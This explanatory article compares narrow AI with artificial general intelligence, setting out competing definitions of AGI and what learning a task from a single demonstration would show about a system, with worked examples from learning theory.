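# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: learning a new skill from a single demonstration

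## What is the difference between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence?

Narrow AI is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, reading X-rays or sorting photographs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothesised system with the range of human cognitive abilities, able to take on tasks its makers never prepared it for. Narrow systems have usually needed thousands or millions of examples to perform well, while people often seem to need very few. Many people therefore now treat learning from a single demonstration (one recorded or live performance of a task) as a sign of generality. How strongly it indicates generality depends on what the learner could already do.

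### How a narrow system gets its skill

To build a program that tells photographs of cats, dogs and horses apart, developers collect photographs and have people label each one. They then set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, and ends with one score for each label. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

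p(cat) = e^s(cat) / (e^s(cat) + e^s(dog) + e^s(horse))

Here s(cat) is the score for "cat", and so on. Next comes the error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat and p(cat) is 0.2, the error is about 1.61. If p(cat) is 0.9, the error is only about 0.11. The computer works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

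new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It then repeats this with the next photographs, often going through the whole collection dozens of times. Nobody writes a rule about whiskers, and any regularity that lowers the error can end up in the weights, which is why the method works so well but can also go wrong.

Supervised learning trains a system on examples that humans have labelled. It works best with very large collections of these examples. The 2012 ImageNet competition, which did much to start the current boom in neural networks, provided about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

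If the finished program is given a photograph of a cow, it will answer cat, dog or horse, perhaps with high confidence, because it has only three outputs and the formula makes their probabilities add up to one. A less obvious failure comes from the training photographs. If nearly all the horses in them stood on grass, relying on the green background lowered the error about as well as relying on the shape of a horse, and nothing in the procedure favours the shape. The program may then label a horse on a beach as a dog. The owner also can't ask it whether an animal is ill, because the labels alone defined its task.

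Engineers who have a horse detector and want a cow detector can label some images of cows and train the same network further. They rarely start again from random weights, because the network's early layers already respond to edges, colours and textures, and its later layers to parts such as legs, all of which are as useful for detecting cows as horses. Using what a system learned on one task to do or learn another is called transfer. Engineers now normally build AI systems this way. They start with pretraining, a long and broad round of training on a very large body of data, and follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round that changes the pretrained weights for a particular job.

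Transfer makes it harder to count how many examples a learner needed. Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose the fine-tuned network recognises cows well after 100 photographs, while a network with random weights would have needed 10,000. The fine-tuned network is a hundred times as sample-efficient on cows, but it was first trained on a million other photographs. Those photographs count when comparing how much data two learners needed from the very beginning, but not when measuring how much more data a learner needs for its next task.

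### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

A narrow system can be better than any human at its one task. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its engineers had written a great deal of chess knowledge into it, and it searched through huge numbers of possible continuations, relying little on learning from examples. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that none of this could readily be applied to another kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed the machine. They said the same of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Preparing Watson for insurance work or a call centre would have required new programming and people to score a lot of data, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

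AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to play the board game Go and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. It had trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward signal (here, a win or a loss) and adjusts itself to earn more reward. During play it also searched ahead through possible moves. Later versions drastically reduced the need for human games and Go-specific design. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in the 2021 report of a Stanford-based study panel, classed AlphaGo as a triumph of narrow AI despite its ability to learn, because DeepMind had a general method for producing a player but the resulting player could only play Go.

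News reports can obscure the distinction. AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi with one learning procedure, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and training on Go did not help the chess network. AlphaGo cannot play chess even at a basic level, as O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* notes, and Deep Blue cannot play Go. A human Go champion who has just heard the rules of chess for the first time can play it, though badly.

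Skill and generality are separate measurements. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the pocket calculator as the extreme case because its skill is superhuman but it is about as narrow as a machine can be.

### Where the terms came from

The founders of the field wanted to build something broad. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on some part of this in one summer. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described a program whose name reflected this ambition, the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple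 rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve logic puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it did not learn.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that the AI researcher Pei Wang still updates (Wang, 2007), general intelligence turned out to be very hard to achieve, and most of the field moved to special-purpose systems during the 1970s and 1980s. "AI" gradually came to mean those systems, and people who still wanted to build general intelligence needed another name for it.

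The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it for machines at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, able to "reason with general knowledge" and to take over human work from running a mine to planning a battle. The phrase did not catch on. It came up again, apparently independently, around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled dropping the working title "Real AI" because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) published the book under that name.

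The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains that "strong AI" was unsuitable because philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", was an odd description of Deep Blue. The term "narrow AI" remained in use. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel apply it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, and say that such work made up the vast majority of the field.

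Not everyone accepts that these terms have a definite meaning. The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, used to group unrelated projects that a funder might like (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Protein-structure prediction, chess programs and machine translation still share the label, which makes them sound like one technology. Her criticism of the broad term is fair, but it applies less to the distinction between narrow and general AI. That distinction concerns what a single trained system can do, which researchers can test without settling what intelligence is.

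"General" is harder to define. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one able to solve every problem. This description does not specify how much experience is proper. Definitions of AGI still differ over whether breadth or speed of learning matters most.

### Why language models strain the division

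A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in much the same way as the animal classifier. Its input is a stretch of text instead of a photograph. The possible labels are all the words in a vocabulary (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and the correct label is the one that comes next in the document. In AI100's example, "book" should receive a high probability after "I really enjoyed reading your", and "coffee" a low one. Training calculates the error and adjusts the model in the same way, but nobody has to label the examples because the text already contains the correct answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

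That is technically one narrow task, but a model that does it well enough can translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. The landmark was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion weights. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) describes it as handling a wide range of language tasks without extensive fine-tuning. Users could type an instruction alone (zero-shot learning), or add one worked example (one-shot) or a few (few-shot), and the model would often continue in the same manner with its weights unchanged, which is called in-context learning. A language model's input is text, which can describe nearly any task, whereas the animal classifier's input had no place for a question.

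Researchers disagree about whether such a model is narrow or general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The argument is that next-word prediction is special because a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world to do it well, and after that there is no obvious limit to what it can be asked to do. Joscha Bach, who was among the early AGI researchers, takes the opposite view. Bach says in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole Internet, and that it should learn much better than a person while reading far less.

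Language models do train on large amounts of text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and by 2024 Meta was training its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion, or over ten trillion words. But Agüera y Arcas and Bach hardly contradict each other, since Agüera y Arcas is considering what the finished model can do and Bach what it took to make it. A system can have a broad range of abilities and still be a very slow learner. The terms "narrow" and "general" were coined when few systems were either broad or quick to learn, and they don't distinguish between the two qualities.

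Confusion about what AGI means makes it hard to know what evidence would count against a claim that it has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed.

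### Three things that "learning from a single demonstration" can mean

A system can succeed at a task after one demonstration in at least three ways. This makes speed of learning harder to test than it sounds, although it seems easier to test than intelligence. For example, a household robot might watch a person do a chore once.

A robot that copies a task after one demonstration may be recognising a task it already knows. If its training included thousands of recordings of people putting mugs on shelves, along with recordings of 999 other chores, then a person putting a mug on a shelf only has to show the robot which of the 1,000 known chores is wanted. About ten yes-or-no answers, or the words "put the mug away", would be enough to do that. In this case the demonstration serves as an instruction and does not add to the robot's skills.

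The robot may be recombining known skills. This time the person opens a drawer, puts a roll of tape inside, closes the drawer and sets a cup on top of the cabinet. The robot can already open, grasp, place and close, but nobody has trained it on this sequence with these objects. It learns the order of the steps and where each object goes from the demonstration. This is real learning, and it is useful because much everyday work consists of old actions in new arrangements. But the robot is still limited to actions it already knows. If one step is to tie up the tape with string and the robot has never handled string, understanding the plan perfectly will not be enough to complete the task.

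Or the robot may be acquiring a new skill, such as tying the string. It would have to learn from one demonstration a new way of moving, how string slides and tightens, and what to do when a loop slips. If the person's loop did not slip, the demonstration does not show how to recover. The robot would have to work that out from what it has already learned about soft objects or learn it through practice afterwards.

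The boundaries are not sharp, since any new skill will reuse some old movements. A robot that can already thread a cable, for example, has part of what it needs to tie a knot. A video of one successful attempt looks the same in all three cases, but experiments can do a good deal to tell them apart. If a spoken or typed name for the task works as well as the demonstration, the robot was probably recognising something familiar. If it copes with new sequences but fails as soon as one step calls for an unfamiliar movement, it was recombining movements it already knew. Showing that a skill is new requires knowing what was in the training data, which is often the hardest thing to find out for systems pretrained on a large part of the Internet.

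## Is generality about how much a system can do or how fast it learns?

Suppose system A can perform 1,000 tasks but cannot learn another, while system B can perform only 10 but can learn any new task from a single demonstration. At first, A can perform a hundred times as many tasks as B. B catches up after 990 demonstrations and can perform more tasks than A after 991.

Breadth is the number of things a system can do at a given moment, while learning speed is how quickly it picks up new ones. Many definitions of AGI include both without specifying how much of each a system needs. The book that gave AGI its name already included both in its description. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage, which describes systems that solve a variety of complex problems and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about".

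### Universal intelligence

The broadest definition is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on dozens of informal definitions and condensed them into one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. μ is an environment, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses, that returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale where no environment can give more than 1 in total. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that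 describes it. Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

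The sum has no term for learning, yet B scores higher than A. An agent does not know in advance which environment it is in and has to find out by acting, so an agent that cannot learn collects little reward in unfamiliar environments. Legg and Hutter compared Deep Blue with a very crude learner, which keeps a table of the reward that followed each action and usually repeats the action that has worked best. The crude learner scores higher because it gains a little reward almost everywhere, while Deep Blue gains reward only at chess. System A is much like Deep Blue, but with 1,000 games instead of one.

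How much learning speed matters depends on when an environment gives its rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward each time its action differs from its previous one, and the reward halves every round. An agent that takes ten rounds to notice this has missed more than 99% of the available reward. Other environments spread their rewards over a long time, so a slow learner loses very little. Fast learning therefore raises the score, but an agent can score high without it.

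The definition is hard to apply because no program can compute K in general. K, the length of the shortest program, also depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language, and a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly capable agents but had no elegant solution. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) still described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward".

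The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. A different weighting can reverse the ranking of A and B. If only A's 1,000 tasks counted, A would score higher, but by no more than the reward B misses before its first example of each task.

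### Definitions that measure machines against people

Most recent definitions use human abilities as the yardstick, and an employer or a regulator does not need a score over every possible environment. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions before proposing their own. Two of the nine differ on whether a system must be able to learn. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The roboticist Murray Shanahan described an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". If A's 1,000 tasks happened to include most paid work, and A did them autonomously and better than people, it would meet OpenAI's definition, but it could never meet Shanahan's because it cannot learn new tasks.

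"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The performance levels rise from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and "Expert" (at least the 90th) to "Superhuman". A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors "Emerging AGI" and judged that no public system had reached "Competent AGI".

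The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks and explicitly includes learning new skills, which rules out A, however long its list of tasks grows. B is not a Competent AGI on its first day either, because that level requires competence at most tasks and B can do only 10. It would qualify after enough demonstrations. The framework sets no limit on the number of demonstrations, so a system that needed 10,000 examples of each new task could also qualify.

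According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that Levels of AGI, with its two columns, treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. They proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. This scale is finer, but A still outranks B if we simply count the tasks each has mastered.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a more concrete approach and set an exam. To count as AGI under their definition, a system must be at least the equal of a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To decide what to test, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The exam covers ten abilities, worth 10 percentage points each, and only a score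 of 100% counts as AGI. They graded two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
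| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero scores for long-term memory storage are directly relevant to learning from a demonstration. People can easily answer the questions in that part, such as what someone they met yesterday is called or how to format a balance sheet to the new standard discussed this week. In one item, the system must learn a procedure and carry it out later when it hears the procedure's name. This is very close to learning a task from one demonstration, with a delay before the system performs it.

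A system can broaden its range of tasks only if it retains what it learns. If system B learns each task perfectly but loses it when the session ends, it can do only its original 10 tasks and whatever it has learned in the current session, so it never catches up with A.

Developers partly compensate for a model's poor retention by putting long records of earlier work into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

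The scoring is easier to criticise than the choice of abilities. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist, and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. Such a system loses only 10 of the exam's 100 points. Outside memory storage, the exam gives only one point for working out an unstated rule from feedback, so system A could in principle score close to 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten marks as well as the total.

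According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the theory fixes the list of abilities, but assessors choose the weights, the way of combining scores and the memory conditions. The memory conditions could easily decide the result. A model allowed to write notes to a file and read them the next day might pass items on which the same model scores zero without the file.

Burnell and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind included Morris and Legg, list ten faculties, including learning. They propose to compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, without combining the results into a total. A system below the median on even one faculty has, in their terms, significant cognitive weaknesses, so A's 1,000 tasks cannot make up for its inability to learn. They prefer to test the whole system, including its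 harness (the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions). They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also say that good tests are scarce in some areas, including learning.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that adding up skills was the wrong approach. He considered skill at a task weak evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge, as IBM did for Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

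OpenAI Five, one of Chollet's examples, is a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet adds that a large enough lookup table, listing situations and the right response to each, could master any video game while hardly generalising at all.

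Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, gives more weight to valuable ones, and allows for the chance that training fails. Priors are what a learner brings to a task before seeing any example of it. To put everything on one scale, Chollet starts from the shortest program that solves the task well enough and expresses the other quantities as fractions of its length:

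- Priors are the fraction that the learner's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that its training provides, added up step by step.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing when the starting state is combined with the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet illustrates the last of these, which is the least familiar, with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards simple explanations on average, whereas Chollet measures how far the simplest explanation of the training data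 falls short on the test.

To see how the ratio works, suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and three learners all reach the same skill, which counts as 1. A quick learner starts with knowledge worth 200 of those bits and gets another 300 from one demonstration, so it has to cover the remaining 500 by generalising. A slow learner starts with the same knowledge but needs to see the demonstration five times. It absorbs nothing until the fifth showing, so the same 300 bits count as new each time. A prepared learner starts with 900 bits and gets 50 from one demonstration, which leaves 50.

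| Learner | Demonstrations | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Slow | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.7 = 0.29 |
| Prepared | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 |

The quick learner and the prepared learner both succeed after one demonstration, but the quick learner scores about 19 times as high on Chollet's measure. The prepared learner resembles the household robot that already knew 1,000 chores.

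System A scores poorly on Chollet's measure because its 1,000 tasks require almost no generalisation, since it can already do them, and it fails at everything else. Chollet treats a finished skill as the product of intelligence, much as a proof is the product of a mathematician. System B learns a new task from a single example, but it would also score poorly if its makers had given it nearly everything it needed for each task.

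Chollet's measure is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on shortest programs. Chollet therefore recommends a rougher comparison of systems with similar priors, based on which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that Chollet published with the measure, is an attempt to make this comparison possible. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unstated rule, and solving it is meant to require only priors that people have from early childhood. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on these puzzles, accordingly describes AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

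The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence "reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency", though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This doubt is reasonable, because an experienced doctor who can no longer form new memories can still make difficult diagnoses, and most people would call that intelligent. Chollet's measure is good for predicting how a system will cope with a task its makers didn't foresee, but it is a poor guide to how useful the system is today.

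### Whether general intelligence exists at all

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, objects to the word "general". In a talk in Paris that year, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that in December he dismissed the whole concept, arguing that even humans are not really generalists.

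The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He sees human brains and AI foundation models (large pretrained models such as those behind chatbots) as approximations of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

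LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is very good for a human, but a program that plays far better is no longer particularly hard to write, so they consider humans as a species bad at chess. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that even if so, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

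For example, a rule that assigns yes or no, without any pattern, to every combination of 30 switches has 2^30 entries, a little over a billion. The only way to learn the rule is to learn every entry, which nobody could do in a lifetime. A person with an endless notebook and unlimited time could, and that is the sort of ability Hassabis was describing. So the two sides largely agree about what humans can do, but differ over whether "general" should mean what a learner could do in principle or in practice.

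Only the practical sense of generality is useful for describing learning from a single example. Chollet's lookup table can also learn any rule of this kind, given enough memory and data. Hassabis's conditions remove the limits that separate a fast learner from a slow one. They support the claim that brains can learn a very wide range of things, but not any claim about how quickly brains learn them.

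Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score very high on their measure of universal intelligence, because so much of the brain handles information from human senses. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so fitness is a meaningful general trait. Human bodies can climb mountains and swim across lakes, although they evolved for neither, but they cannot survive on Venus. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and that generality comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks.

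Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it hardly is one, since something can be general within limits. A general hospital, for example, does not treat animals. They are also wrong to list Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, among definitions that emphasise performance over adaptation, since it names learning new tasks as a key prerequisite for generality. They fault Legg and Hutter for the same emphasis, but an agent must adapt to do well across environments it has never met. They are more convincing when they argue that nobody can test a machine on an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas the speed at which it learns a new one can be measured.

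"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is a proposed replacement for AGI. It means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. It is measured by how quickly the system learns new skills. Its proponents' slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They argue that finite resources favour specialists, partly on the basis of the no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no learning method is best for every problem.

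The definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, even though the slogan sounds like a case for narrow AI. A learner that can learn to beat people at every human task is extremely broad. The slogan and the definition are consistent only if the learner is general and what it produces is specialised, as with AlphaZero and its separate network for each game. Chollet makes the same distinction between the learner and the finished skill.

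The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues also has gaps. It does not define which tasks are useful and, more seriously for this question, it measures only learning speed, without adjusting for prior knowledge. The quick learner and the prepared learner each need one demonstration, so they would score the same.

A separate complaint is that nobody can say exactly what generality is. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that there is no mature formal theory of it. Legg and Hutter proposed a formula, as did Chollet, but nobody can compute the value of either for a real machine. The supplement still argues that the concept is meaningful, because humans had to learn how to build moon rockets, and that ability to learn is obviously different from what a mouse or Deep Blue can do.

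The supplement gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to an address she has never visited. The supplement advises asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. The example also shows the limits of counting what a system can do, since Alice would win a test that included only her routes.

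### Where the definitions place learning from one example

The table compares the definitions. Its second column assumes that B keeps what it learns and that the comparison takes place on the first day, before anyone has taught B anything new.

| Definition | A or B? | Is one-shot learning necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | B | No, though speed raises the score | For a high score, only if it works in nearly every environment |
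| OpenAI's charter | A, if its tasks cover most paid work | No | No |
| Shanahan | B | No, learning may be slow | Yes, if it covers the human range of tasks |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Neither reaches "Competent AGI" | No, but some ability to learn is | No, the system must also perform most tasks well |
| Ten-ability exam (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A probably scores higher, but neither reaches 100% | In effect yes, for the memory items | No |
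| Ten-faculty profile (Burnell and colleagues) | Neither matches people throughout | No, the standard is the median adult | No |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | B, unless its priors do most of the work | No, efficiency is a matter of degree | No, a prepared learner scores low |
| ARC Prize | B | Yes, wherever one example is enough for a person | Yes, if it covers every skill a human can acquire |
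| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | B, if it ends up better than people | No, but faster is better | No, the resulting skill must exceed human skill |

No definition in the table treats learning one task, or a few, from a single demonstration as enough. Where the answer in the last column is yes, it depends mostly on the attached condition. A system that could learn every human task would satisfy Shanahan's definition even if it needed a hundred examples of each. None of the definitions would be satisfied by a system that could learn any new card game from one example but could learn nothing else. B looks impressive because it can learn "any" task, and that range accounts for most of its generality.

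A system doesn't have to learn every skill from a single demonstration to count as AGI. Only the ARC Prize definition requires it to match human learning speed on all kinds of tasks, and people often need far more than one example. Nobody learns to drive or play the violin from a single demonstration, so a machine that needed several hours of driving lessons would not fall short of that standard.

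## How can a single example ever be enough?

A program that only memorises will never learn a general rule, however many examples it sees. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that stores every e-mail its user has marked as spam. It catches exact copies of those e-mails but misses a copy with one word changed. A better filter has to guess which features made the old e-mails spam, and many guesses fit the same e-mails. One example can be enough only if the learner's earlier knowledge already rules out most of those guesses or makes them very unlikely.

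### Counting bits and examples

A yes-or-no label gives a learner at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Ten labels can come in 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 rules. Picking one rule out of N takes at least log2 N labels, and usually more, because the learner can often partly predict the next label. If it is already 95% sure that the next label will be "yes", that label gives only about 0.29 bits on average.

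A single demonstration can contain far more information than a robot needs to identify the plan. Ten seconds of video, at 30 small frames a second (224 by 224 pixels), comes to about 360 million bits before compression. Most of those bits record details such as the wallpaper, the light and the demonstrator's sleeves. Suppose the demonstrator opens a drawer, puts tape inside, closes it and sets a cup on top. If the robot knows 50 actions and 20 objects, each of the four steps is one of 1,000 combinations, or about ten bits. The whole plan is then about 40 bits, enough to pick out one plan from a trillion. To find those 40 bits among the 360 million, the robot must already know what counts as an action and what counts as an object.

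Learning theorists have turned this kind of counting into a guarantee. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It receives m labelled examples, which come at random from the same source as the cases it will meet later, and picks any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules (|H| is the number of rules in H), so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

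m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. For 2^1000 candidate rules, the formula gives 20 × (693.1 + 3.0), or about 14,000 examples; for eight, it gives 20 × (2.1 + 3.0), or about 100.

Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples, so the number of examples needed stays manageable even for a very large set of candidates. But the set of all possible rules is too large. There are 2^(2^30) ways to assign yes or no to the combinations of 30 switches, and for that many rules the formula gives about 15 billion examples, more than ten times the number of combinations.

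The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, which may be far more than a learner needs. It still asks for 60 examples when there is only one candidate rule and nothing left to learn, and three well-chosen labels could settle a choice among eight. It also treats all candidates alike. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use a related bound in which each rule h has a prior probability P(h), fixed before the learner sees any data:

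error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, so the number of candidates no longer matters. A learner that gives the correct rule a prior of 1/8 is as well off as if it had only eight rules to consider, even if there are 2^1000 others. But probabilities have to add up to one, so it can give at most eight rules a prior that high.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

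A learner could try to avoid favouring any rule. Suppose it must work out which whole numbers from 1 to 100 belong to some set. There are 2^100 possible sets, and this learner treats them all as equally likely. Learning that 16 belongs rules out half of the sets, and exactly half of those left contain 32. After it learns that 8, 2 and 64 also belong, exactly half of the remaining sets still contain 32. Even when it knows the answer for 99 of the numbers, it has only a 50% chance of being right about the last one.

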